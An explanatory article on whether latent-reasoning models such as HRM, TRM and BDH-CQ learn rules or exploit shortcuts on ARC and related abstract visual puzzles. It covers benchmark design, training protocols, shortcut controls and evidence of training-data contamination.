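# Latent-reasoning models on ARC and other abstract visual puzzles: do they learn rules or memorise regularities?

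## What are latent-reasoning models, and what does an ARC task ask of them?

Latent-reasoning models are neural networks that carry out the intermediate steps of a problem in their hidden states (the arrays of numbers computed between input and output) instead of in written text. Since 2025, several small models of this type have drawn attention for their scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles in which a solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a good score suggests that a model can learn rules, but it could also come from regularities the model absorbed in training that happen to give right answers. Researchers disagree about which explanation is correct, and much of the disagreement is about what a model was given in training and how much the test puzzles differed from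 it.

### Reasoning without writing

Most language models that reason do it in text. The model computes a hidden state, converts it into one token (a word or piece of a word), adds the token to the text, and processes the longer text to get the next hidden state. A long calculation therefore produces a long text, called a chain of thought. Converting a hidden state into a token loses information, because the hidden state can carry traces of several possible next steps, while the token is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary.

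Coconut, a method from 2024, skips the conversion to words. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes it, Coconut feeds the hidden state straight back into the model as the input for the next position, in place of the numerical form of a word. These positions replace an equal number of written tokens, and only the final answer comes out as words. Because the hidden state isn't reduced to a single word, it can in principle hold several candidate continuations at once. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model uses that capacity.

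The drawback is that people can't readily understand the intermediate states, as *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) notes. When a latent-reasoning model solves a puzzle, it doesn't output the rule it used. Researchers have to look for evidence of the rule in the model's answers to carefully altered puzzles or in measurements of its hidden states.

A designer can give such a model more computation by adding depth or width. Sending the hidden state through the same layers repeatedly adds depth, while adding positions to the sequence, as Coconut does, adds width. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes looping through layers from carrying a hidden state along a sequence. Three forms of latent-reasoning model matter for abstract visual puzzles, and they use these methods differently.

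Small recursive models start from random weights, with no language training, and repeatedly apply one network to their own hidden state. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with 7 million.

Other models take in the demonstrations of a puzzle at the moment of answering and then iterate in hidden state. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, present a 150-million-parameter example from the company Pathway. It keeps a memory $S$, which changes with each demonstration $D_t$, and a workspace $H$, which it fills from the query $x^*$ and then updates $R$ times before decoding an answer $\hat{y}$:

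$$S_t = U_\theta(S_{t-1}, D_t)$$

$$H_0 = E_\theta(x^*, S_K), \qquad H_{r+1} = F_\theta(H_r, S_K), \qquad \hat{y} = G_\theta(H_R)$$

$K$ is the number of demonstrations. The model's weights, $\theta$, stay fixed throughout, so any information the model gains about this particular puzzle must be stored in $S$. The exact update rules are proprietary, so outsiders can study the system's behaviour but not rebuild it.

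The remaining form is the multimodal language model, which handles both images and text. In *CoLT* (2026), for example, the model splits its reasoning into $K$ steps and feeds the last layer's hidden state at each step back in as the next input. Each of these hidden-state vectors replaces a stretch of written reasoning. Related models place continuous vectors, called latent visual tokens, between their text tokens to carry visual information.

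The small models are useful to study because researchers can know how they were trained. Large reasoning models now come close to saturating the first version of ARC, as *PotARCin* (2026) observes, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly what went into their training. This makes it hard to tell whether they are reasoning on the spot or are familiar with similar puzzles. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) gives this as a reason to work with models that a university group can train from scratch under known conditions.

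### One task, worked by hand

An ARC task consists of a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more queries, which are input grids without their outputs. Task 0520fde7, from the public training set, is one of the easier ones. In the grids below, a dot stands for an empty cell, B for blue, R for red and G for grey. The demonstration pairs come from geometor's *005 • History*, a log of a language model's attempt at the task, and the query comes from geometor's *005 • Response*.

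```
          input            output

Pair 1    B . . G . B .    . . .
          . B . G B B B    . R .
          B . . G . . .    . . .

Pair 2    B B . G . B .    . R .
          . . B G B B B    . . R
          B B . G . B .    . R .

Pair 3    . . B G . . .    . . .
          B B . G B . B    R . .
          . B B G B . B    . . R

Query     B . B G B . B    ?
          . B . G B . B
          B . B G . B .
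```

The grey column divides each input into two three-by-three panels. The outputs are also three by three, so a reasonable guess is that each output combines the two panels. In pair 1, the left panel has blue cells at the top left, the centre and the bottom left. The right panel has blue cells at the top middle and all along the middle row. Only the centre is blue in both panels, and it is the only red cell in the output.

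Pair 1 alone doesn't settle the rule, because "always paint the centre red" fits it equally well. Pair 2 rules that out, because the panels overlap at the top middle, middle right and bottom middle, and exactly those cells are red. Pair 3 also fits the overlap rule, with overlaps at the middle left and bottom right. The rule "mark every cell that is blue in either panel" fails on pair 1, where it would paint six cells instead of only the centre.

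So the rule is to mark the cells filled in both panels. In the query's top row the panels overlap at the left and right corners. In the middle row the left panel has only its centre cell filled and the right panel only its two outer cells, so there is no overlap, and in the bottom row the pattern is reversed. The answer is:

```
R . R
. . .
. . .
```

Engdahl and colleagues note that the grids don't label the panels, the overlay or the meaning of red. The solver has to work out all of this from three examples, then build the output from scratch, including its height and width.

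Other tasks share only this format. According to the *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmark, a task has two to ten demonstration pairs (typically three) and one to three queries (typically one). Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. People wrote most of the original tasks by hand. Chollet (2019), who introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains that this was because a solver could succeed on tasks generated by a single program by reverse-engineering that program.

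### Scores and sets

The usual score is pass@2. The solver may submit two output grids for each query, and a task counts as solved only if, for every one of its queries, one of the two grids is right in every cell. Pass@2 is the share of tasks solved. (Chollet originally allowed three attempts.)

A model's score can be much lower when whole tasks are counted instead of single queries. Engdahl and colleagues ran BDH-CQ on ConceptARC, a set of 160 ARC-like tasks with three queries each. It got 374 of the 480 queries (78%) right within two attempts, but solved only 95 of the 160 tasks (59%). On 52 tasks it got only one or two of the three queries right. A solver that had found the rule should get all three, unless it made mistakes in applying it. Unfamiliar material probably doesn't explain the misses, since the model's training data included ConceptARC data.

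The public evaluation set of the first ARC has 419 queries for 400 tasks, so nearly every task is scored on a single grid. A pass@2 score on that set can hardly show this kind of inconsistency.

ARC has two versions in the static grid format. Chollet released the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder tasks.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 |
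| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 |

Sources differ on some of these counts. Chollet's 2019 paper reports 200 private tasks, while ironbar's *Data Understanding*, a competitor's notes, puts the hidden competition set at 100. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists 400 training tasks carried over from the first version. The guide gives 1,000, and the benchmark's repository, *ARC AGI 2*, describes a mix of old and new tasks.

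Anyone can download the public sets. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private tasks off the internet but runs outside companies' models on them, so it can't guarantee that they stay secret. The private tasks never leave the competition platform. The ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets match in difficulty to within one percentage point. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* points out that the ARC-AGI-1 sets weren't calibrated this way, so even a model that hasn't overfitted is expected to score somewhat lower on a hidden set than on a public one.

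### What ARC was built to measure

Chollet designed ARC around a definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes into account the system's prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

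With enough training data or hand-written knowledge, a program can become excellent at chess without being able to learn anything else, so skill alone doesn't show a general ability to learn. A person who plays chess well must have acquired the skill through some more general ability, and Chollet argues that people wrongly assume the same of machines. ARC therefore gives little practice per task and tries to limit the knowledge a solver needs to what small children know about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. *PotARCin* treats the demonstrations as the experience and the rule that the solver infers from them as the skill.

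How much experience a small recursive model uses depends on what counts as experience. Such models train on augmented copies of each task, made by rotating, mirroring or recolouring its grids. With TRM's reference settings, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck count about 300,300 presentations of a training pair for one task with three demonstrations. This could be seen as an enormous amount of practice, or as computation on information that comes only from the three pairs and the assumption that a rotated or recoloured task is still valid. Chollet's definition allows the second reading because it treats computational efficiency as a separate quantity. Either way, a person needs to look at the three pairs only a few times.

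### Four meanings of "new"

Papers on these models often claim success on "out-of-distribution" puzzles, meaning puzzles that differ from the training data. The phrase covers at least four situations.

The mildest case is a new query from a task whose demonstrations were in the training data, so the model has already seen examples of the rule. HRM's standard ARC result is of this type. ARC Prize reports that HRM trained on demonstration pairs from all 400 public evaluation tasks and then answered those tasks' queries, whose outputs were not in the training data.

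A new task built from familiar concepts requires more of the model. It may have trained on many tasks about symmetry, counting or overlap, but never on this combination of them, which it has to work out from the demonstrations. A person who has practised only on ARC's training set faces the same situation in its evaluation sets.

A task can also apply a familiar rule at a new size or depth. Engdahl and colleagues, for instance, gave BDH-CQ demonstrations with shapes nested one to three frames deep, then tested it on queries with deeper nesting. The rule is the same, but a method that works only up to three frames will fail.

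The furthest step is to a new kind of puzzle in a different format, such as the tasks in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes them as interactive environments that an agent must adapt to as it goes, whereas the first two versions of ARC-AGI present finished grids.

These four are only loosely ordered. A hand-written program for task 0520fde7, for example, would handle panels of any size but fail on every other task. Even so, what each result shows about latent-reasoning models depends on where it falls in that order. A model could succeed on new queries of trained tasks by storing 400 separate rules, yet be unable to acquire another without more training.

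Chollet distinguishes between tasks that are new to a system and tasks that are also new to its developers. A task can be absent from a model's training data even though the developers have known it for years and tuned their design on it. Developers have been able to do this with all the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks since 2019. Only hidden tasks test what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, where neither the system nor its developers have encountered the task before.

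### When a model trains on a task

Which of these situations a score belongs to depends largely on the order of training and testing. Three terms describe it:

- **Transductive training** includes the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, though not their query outputs. Example: HRM trains one shared model on the demonstrations of the same 400 evaluation tasks it will answer.
- **An inductive protocol** finishes training the shared model before any part of the evaluation tasks comes in. Example: VARC, a model that treats ARC as image-to-image translation, does its shared training without the evaluation tasks.
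- **Test-time training** updates the weights on the demonstrations of the one task at hand. Example: VARC makes 50 altered copies of a test task, trains on them and the original, and only then answers the query.

VARC appears twice because an inductive protocol can include test-time training, as long as each task starts from the same shared weights. BDH-CQ is stricter because its weights do not change once training ends.

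"Inductive" and "transductive" also have a second meaning in the ARC literature. Li, Hu and colleagues call a solver inductive if it first infers a function that explains the examples, and transductive if it predicts the output grid directly. VARC is transductive in this second sense, although its training protocol is inductive in the first sense. HRM is transductive in both senses.

A hidden test set doesn't make a protocol inductive either. When ARC Prize ran HRM on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the model trained and answered in a single run of more than nine hours. HRM's developers hadn't seen these tasks, but the model trained on the demonstrations before it answered.

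## How can a model pass an abstract visual test without learning the rule?

A model can solve a task it never saw in training without learning the task's rule. It may instead use a shortcut, a regularity in the data that also leads to the right answer. Researchers have found shortcuts in several abstract visual tests and redesigned the tests to block them, but each redesign leaves other shortcuts open. How strongly a good score suggests that a model learned the rule therefore depends on which shortcuts the test blocks.

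### Wrong answers that point to the right one

RAVEN, a dataset from 2019, is an early example. Its puzzles follow the format of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. Eight pictures fill a three-by-three grid except for the bottom right corner. Features such as shape, size and colour change along the rows according to rules, and the solver picks the missing picture from eight candidates, so guessing gives a score of 12.5%.

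Li (2025) explains in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* that the features of the seven wrong candidates were so unevenly distributed that the right answer could stand out as the candidate most similar to the others. Suppose the right answer is a large grey square, and each wrong candidate changes one feature, giving a small grey square, a large black square, a large grey circle and so on. Most of the candidates are then large, most are grey and most are square, so a solver can find the right answer without looking at the puzzle by choosing the most common size, colour and shape.

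I-RAVEN, a repaired version of RAVEN from 2021, keeps the puzzles but balances the candidate answers. In the simplest case, three features with two values each give eight candidates, one for every combination. Four are large and four small, four grey and four black, four square and four round, so counting how often each value appears no longer helps a model pick the answer. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, chose I-RAVEN over RAVEN for this reason.

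Hiding the puzzle is a direct way to measure how much the candidates reveal about the answer. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) did this in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* with their own matrix dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the eight candidates alone, and it picked the right one 22.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A simpler network given the whole puzzle reached 33.0%, so about half of its margin over guessing could have come from the candidates.

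Another option is to show no candidate answers. Pekar, Benny and Wolf (2020), in *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests*, trained a network to draw the missing picture from the other eight. This makes grading harder, because many pictures can satisfy the same rule. Pekar and colleagues graded the drawings partly with existing networks trained to pick answers, which may use shortcuts themselves. ARC avoids both problems because the solver has to produce the whole grid and only one grid counts as right.

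RAVEN's flaw is easy to reintroduce by accident. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) presents ten kinds of visual puzzle, each with one version in which the model produces the answer and another in which it chooses from five candidates. Each wrong candidate breaks exactly one constraint, which is meant to stop models from ruling it out on superficial grounds. In the matrix puzzles, however, a wrong candidate differs from the right one only in shape, colour, rotation or count. If each of the four wrong candidates alters a different feature, four of the five candidates have the right value for any given feature, and a solver can again find the answer by picking the most common value of each. The version in which the model produces the answer doesn't have this weakness.

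### Withholding rules, features and values

A model that does look at the puzzle may still have memorised how particular rules look in training. To test for this, Barrett and colleagues controlled what PGM's training puzzles contained. Each puzzle has a hidden structure $\mathcal{S}$, a set of one to four triples:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{[r, o, a]\}, \qquad 1 \le |\mathcal{S}| \le 4$$

Here $r$ is a relation such as progression or "exclusive or", $o$ is an object type (shape or line), and $a$ is an attribute such as colour or size. For example, [progression, shape, colour] means that the shades of the shapes progress steadily along the rows or columns. Because a program builds every puzzle from its triples, the researchers could keep chosen triples, attributes or values out of the training puzzles and put them in every test puzzle.

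They trained their best model, the Wild Relation Network, separately under each of eight such regimes. The table compares its accuracy on new puzzles like those in its training set with its accuracy on puzzles containing the withheld element.

| Withheld from training | Familiar kind of puzzle | Withheld kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Every second colour and size value (interpolation) | 79.0% | 64.4% |
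| Some pairs of triples | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Some pairs of attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Some single triples | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| All rules on line type | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| All rules on shape colour | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Upper half of colour and size values (extrapolation) | 69.3% | 17.2% |

When no type of puzzle is withheld from training, the network does as well on test puzzles as on validation puzzles, so a researcher who ran only that test might conclude that it had learned the rules. It also does fairly well on values between those it has seen. On values beyond its training range, its accuracy falls almost to chance, although the rules are the same. It does no better than chance when it has to apply a relation to the colour of shapes for the first time, even though it has applied relations to the colour of lines.

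Barrett and colleagues point out that the network may fail to extrapolate because it doesn't register shades and sizes it never saw in training. If so, the score shows little about whether it learned the progression rule. They also trained the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as answer it. This raised accuracy on withheld pairs of triples from 41.9% to 56.3%, but extrapolation accuracy stayed near chance, at 15.5%.

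Li's experiment rules out the perceptual explanation for one of its models by turning I-RAVEN puzzles into lists of numbers that stand for each shape's features. Li trained this model, a transformer, on puzzles without any progression rules. It solved 92.6% of puzzles with familiar rules and 47.0% of puzzles with the missing rule. When Li withheld arithmetic rules as well, accuracy on puzzles with missing rules dropped to 31.5%. Both scores on missing rules are well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so some of what the transformer learned carried over, but much less than one would expect from a general ability to work out rules. Many of the errors were near misses. On puzzles with a single central shape and a missing progression rule, the transformer got 97% of the individual numbers right but only 45% of the answers.

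Newer designs do better, but their scores still drop when attributes are held out. PoNG, an image-based network that Małkiński and Mańdziuk introduced in 2025, solves 95.9% of I-RAVEN puzzles. On A-I-RAVEN, a variant that holds out attributes, it scores between 59% and 80% with one attribute held out, depending on the attribute, and between 32% and 45% with two.

A still harder test changes the rules and the puzzle format together. Shi, Li and Xue (2025), in *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning*, trained one network, UCGS-T, on RAVEN and PGM, and then ran it on other kinds of puzzle with no further training. UCGS, the framework behind it, makes this possible by turning every puzzle into a question about how predictable a picture is. To complete a matrix or an analogy, the solver picks the candidate $x$ that is most probable given the other pictures. To find the odd one out among pictures $I_1,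 \dots, I_N$, it picks the one that the rest predict worst:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; p(x \mid \text{context}), \qquad i^{*} = \arg\min_{i}\; p(I_i \mid I_{\neg i})$$

UCGS-T scored well above chance on familiar rules in a new format, with 35.8% on analogies (chance 12.5%) and 84.6% on sorting a picture into one of two groups (chance 50%). It lost most of that advantage on unseen rules or visual concepts, scoring 30.4% on the odd-one-out G1-set (chance 22.5%), 28.8% on the VAP analogies (chance 25%), and 52.8% on a sorting task (chance 50%).

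Shi and colleagues describe the G1-set and VAP results as 5 to 8 points above guessing and interpret them as a certain degree of generalisation. By their own figures, the margins are about 8 and 4 points. One of the weaker networks they trained for comparison gives more reason to doubt that interpretation. It scored only 6.0% on RAVEN, which is worse than guessing, and 14.1% on PGM, but 32.9% on G1-set and 30.7% on VAP, slightly more than UCGS-T on both. These above-chance scores therefore can't depend much on having learned the training rules. Simple visual similarity might be enough, since an odd picture often looks different from the rest.

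### One concept, several tasks, many queries

ARC doesn't offer candidate answers to pick from, but most of its tasks have only one query, and a right answer to one query is weak evidence that a solver has found the rule. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a task about counting and comparing quantities. A right answer to its query doesn't show that the solver can count or compare, because some other strategy may have worked on that grid.

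ConceptARC is a benchmark built to check whether a model has learned the rule behind a task. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten hand-made tasks per concept and three queries per task. The tasks for each concept differ widely. In one task on sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape, and in another, it keeps lines that have the same orientation. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they aren't. A trick that works for one of these tasks is unlikely to work for the others.

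The early results showed why each concept should be tested with several tasks. With three attempts per query, people averaged between 83% and 97% on every concept. The program that had won a 2020 ARC competition ranged from 23% on copying to 77% on extending objects to a boundary, a spread that a single overall score would have hidden.

ConceptARC has two weaknesses. Its tasks have been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on them, and some partial rules still solve all three of a task's queries. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addresses both with ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new tasks on the same 16 concepts. A program assembles each task from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them, and can produce as many examples as needed. Every task has three demonstration pairs and ten queries. The researchers reviewed all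 the tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

The tested language models averaged 54.4% on the old queries and 31.2% on the new ones. Familiarity with the old tasks could explain some of this drop, but the new tasks may also be harder. In the new counting tasks, for example, the solver must draw the count as coloured bars over the input grid, whereas the original tasks mostly used bars standing alone.

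The ten queries per task are more informative. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of all queries correctly and got at least one right on 93% of tasks, but it got all ten right on only 23%. If it had either fully grasped each rule or missed it entirely, it would have got all ten right on about 63% of tasks. If it had had the same independent chance of success on every query, it would have done so on about 1%. The actual figure lies between these two, which suggests that the model often has a rule that covers only some cases, or applies the right rule unreliably. BDH-CQ's results on the original ConceptARC show a similar gap between accuracy on queries and accuracy on whole tasks.

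Mondorf and colleagues also trained two small models, TRM and VARC, from scratch on the demonstration pairs of all 1,600 tasks. TRM then answered 7.4% of the queries correctly, and VARC 17.6%. TRM got all ten queries right on 0.1% of tasks (one or two tasks), and VARC did so on 2%. These scores aren't comparable with the models' published ARC results, because the researchers wanted to see what each model learns from the three pairs themselves and so left out augmentation, test-time training and multiple predictions.

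The researchers suspected that the models were learning partial rules or shortcuts from three example pairs, so they gave VARC 24 pairs per task instead. It then answered 77.4% of the same queries correctly, and all ten queries on 58.3% of tasks. VARC can evidently represent most of these rules, but it needs many more examples than a person would to identify the right one. Its score with 24 pairs beats every language model in the comparison, though those models had only three pairs.

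### Asking for the rule

A solver can also be right on every query for a reason the designers didn't intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by giving the 480 ConceptARC queries to three language models that reason in text: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each query, the model had one attempt to produce the output grid and describe the rule in plain language.

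The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the intended idea, those that fit the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that did not fit them. When four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules, they agreed 85% of the time on average. The researchers compared the models' rules with rules that human participants had written in the original ConceptARC study.

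One task shows a row of colours, and the answer is the one in the middle. The models received the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and, if there are several, return the second smallest. This rule fits the demonstrations and gave the right grid, but it has nothing to do with which colour is in the middle, and the order of the colour numbers is arbitrary.

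The shares below are percentages of each solver's right grids. The models could run Python code and had a medium budget for reasoning.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Humans | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

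On accuracy alone, o3 was slightly ahead of people, with 75.6% of grids right against 73%. But about 27% of its right grids came with an unintended or ill-fitting rule. Beger and colleagues put the human figure at about 7%, or 9% when unclassified rules are left out. Those unclassified rules make the comparison less certain. If all of them were bad rules, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 9%. People also worked from pictures and the models from numbers, and nobody has checked whether people would be misled by numerical patterns if they worked from numbers too.

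For 52.1% of its wrong grids, o3 gave an unintended rule that fit the demonstrations. It gave roughly 137 such rules across all 480 queries, and about 76 of them came with a right grid. Checking only the grid on a single query would therefore miss slightly more than half of these unintended rules.

Accuracy can also understate how well a model understands the rules. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the queries, so it often understood the rule but got the grid wrong.

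A stated rule is only evidence of how a model reached its answer. The rule and the grid agreed in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, which makes it plausible that the models used the rules they gave. But a model could also write a matching explanation for an answer it found some other way. Small recursive models output only a grid, so they can't be tested by comparing the grid with a stated rule.

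### Traces of ARC in a model's training

Researchers can also use the colour numbering to detect whether a model has seen ARC before. ARC tasks usually display 3 as green and 6 as magenta. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model from late 2025, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. Chollet and colleagues still found the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in the model's reasoning.

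The model could hardly have guessed this code, so the line is strong evidence that its training data included ARC material. The colour code appears with the public tasks and in writing about them, so the line isn't evidence that the model had seen the hidden tasks it was answering. Chollet and colleagues argue that exposure to the public tasks can still raise scores if the hidden tasks are similar enough, and that this is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They can't say whether it is deliberate or how large the effect is.

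Beger and colleagues tried to estimate the size of a related effect by replacing the ten digits that encode the puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every rule intact. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks in both forms. Over two runs on ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy fell from 77% and 81% with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%.

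They conclude that the model has overfitted to the usual digits through training on ARC. This is plausible, but grids of digits are probably also far more common in language models' training data than grids of punctuation marks, and that alone could make the symbols harder to work with. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks with symbols, so dependence on the digits accounts for only part of its score.

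### What each control rules out

These controls block different shortcuts, but none blocks all of them. Multimodal models need another control, in which researchers replace the latent visual tokens to see whether the answers depend on those tokens.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on the answer choices alone | Nothing by itself, but it measures how much the choices give away | Shortcuts that combine the puzzle with the choices |
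| Balance the wrong answers, as in I-RAVEN | Finding the answer by counting features | Memorised rules |
| Have the model produce the answer, as in ARC | Elimination and lucky picks among choices | Unintended rules that give the right output |
| Withhold rules, attributes or values, as in PGM | Success through memory of the withheld element | Whether a failure comes from perception or reasoning; visual cues that work without the rule |
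| Use several tasks per concept, as in ConceptARC | Tricks that fit only one task | Earlier exposure to published tasks |
| Use many queries per task, as in ConceptARC-100 | Most partial rules | Unintended rules that hold for every query; correct rules applied carelessly |
| Ask the model to state its rule | Counting a right grid as proof of the intended rule | Whether the model used the rule it stated; models that output only grids |
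| Replace the colour digits with symbols | Reliance on the usual digits | Whether a drop comes from ARC exposure or from unfamiliar symbols |
| Keep the test tasks hidden | Memorised answers to those tasks, if nothing leaks | Practice on similar public tasks |

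## How do recursive models turn a grid into an answer?

HRM, TRM and the later Universal Reasoning Model (URM) handle an ARC query in much the same way. They encode the query as a sequence of numbers, add a learned vector that identifies the task, update a hidden state many times, and convert the result into an output grid. They repeat this for hundreds of altered copies of the query and choose the most common answers. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into TRM, and *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) developed URM. The three differ mainly in how they update the hidden state and in how much of that computation they learn from during training.

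### The grid as a sequence

Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) ran the official code of all three models for *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*. They report that the code places every grid on a canvas of 30 by 30 cells, the largest size ARC allows. Each cell becomes one of twelve tokens: 0 for unused canvas, 1 for the edge of the grid, and 2 to 11 for the ten colours.

Task 0520fde7, the puzzle with two panels and a grey column, shows what this looks like. Its empty cells are black, which becomes token 2, while blue becomes 3, red 4 and grey 7. Edge tokens run along the right side and the bottom of the grid. These are the top left corners of the two canvases, for the query and for its correct answer:

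```
query                    answer

3 2 3 7 3 2 3 1 0        4 2 4 1 0
2 3 2 7 3 2 3 1 0        2 2 2 1 0
3 2 3 7 2 3 2 1 0        2 2 2 1 0
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0        1 1 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
```

The code joins the 30 rows end to end into a sequence of 900 tokens and replaces each token with a learned vector of 512 numbers. The output has the same format. Unlike a language model, these models predict all 900 output tokens at once, so any later update can change any cell.

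Training ignores output positions where the correct token is 0. In this example, only 15 of the 900 positions count, nine for the cells of the answer and six for the edge tokens around them. The edge tokens mark the answer's size. The code recovers a grid by taking the largest rectangle of colour tokens that starts in the top left corner. If the model gets all nine cells right but puts colours where the three right-hand edge tokens belong, the grid comes out too wide and the answer is wrong.

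### A task embedding in place of demonstrations

The query alone doesn't determine the answer. The query of task 0520fde7 has blue, grey and black cells, and nothing in it shows that the answer should mark overlaps or that the marks should be red. A person learns this from the demonstration pairs, but HRM, TRM and URM never receive them alongside the query. ARC Prize points out that HRM gets only the input grid and an identifier for the task and its augmentation.

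The identifier selects a vector, called the task embedding, from a table, and HRM places it in front of the 900 grid vectors. Any information the model has about the rule must be in the task embedding or the network's weights, and training adjusts both.

A task embedding initially contains no information about its task. During training, the model receives the embedding and the input grid of a demonstration pair, and predicts the output grid. Training adjusts both the embedding and the network to reduce errors, until together they reproduce the demonstrated outputs. At test time, the model receives the query with the same embedding. It can't answer a task that has no trained embedding, which ARC Prize calls a major limitation.

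HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had also tried giving the model the demonstrations as context. This worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but task embeddings did significantly better on ARC's small dataset. Quoted parameter counts, such as 7 million for TRM, leave out the table of embeddings, which is many times larger than the network.

### What the models train on

For ARC-AGI-1, the training set contains 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, the 160 ConceptARC tasks, and the 400 public evaluation tasks. Training is transductive because it includes the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, though not their queries. The other tasks contribute both their demonstration pairs and their queries with the correct outputs. Neri and colleagues count 3,988 pairs in total. The equivalent set for ARC-AGI-2 has 1,280 tasks, according to McGovern (2025), who retrained TRM for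 *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*.

The code then makes up to 1,000 further versions of each task. For each version, it picks one of eight rotations and reflections and shuffles the nine colours other than black. It discards duplicates, so some tasks have far fewer versions. A task with only one colour besides black, for instance, has at most 72 (eight orientations times nine colours). This produces about 3.6 million training sequences. During training, the code also shifts the input and output grids together to different places on the canvas.

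Wang and colleagues say HRM learns from about 1,000 examples. For ARC, that is roughly the number of tasks before augmentation, but the model trains on thousands of times as many grid pairs.

Each version of a task has its own embedding. In one version of task 0520fde7, yellow might replace red. The query still wouldn't show the colour of the marks, so the network has to get yellow from that version's embedding.

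Training takes a lot of computation for such small networks. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on ARC for around three days on four H100s. McGovern puts a full run for ARC-AGI-2 at roughly 750,000 weight updates, each on 768 pairs. Neri and colleagues had the computing power for only 50,000 updates on 32 pairs each, less than 0.3% as much training. Their TRM predicted about 60% of the tokens correctly but solved none of the 419 ARC-AGI-1 queries within two attempts. Evidently, a model can learn much about what ARC outputs look like well before it can solve a task.

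### Updating the hidden state

Let $e$ stand for the embedded input, meaning the grid vectors and the task embedding. HRM keeps two hidden states, $z_L$ and $z_H$, each with one vector for every position in $e$. It also has two networks, $f_L$ and $f_H$, with four transformer layers each. A transformer layer first lets each position draw information from all the others, through a mechanism called attention, and then processes each position separately. The updates are:

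$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + e) \quad \text{(twice)}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H + z_L) \quad \text{(once)}$$

HRM goes through this cycle twice, so it applies a network six times in the order L, L, H, L, L, H. An output layer then turns $z_H$ into a score for each of the twelve tokens at every position, and the highest score gives the predicted token. This whole pass is one segment. The refinement loop runs up to 16 segments. The first starts from the same fixed random vectors for every query, and each later segment starts from the hidden states that the previous one produced.

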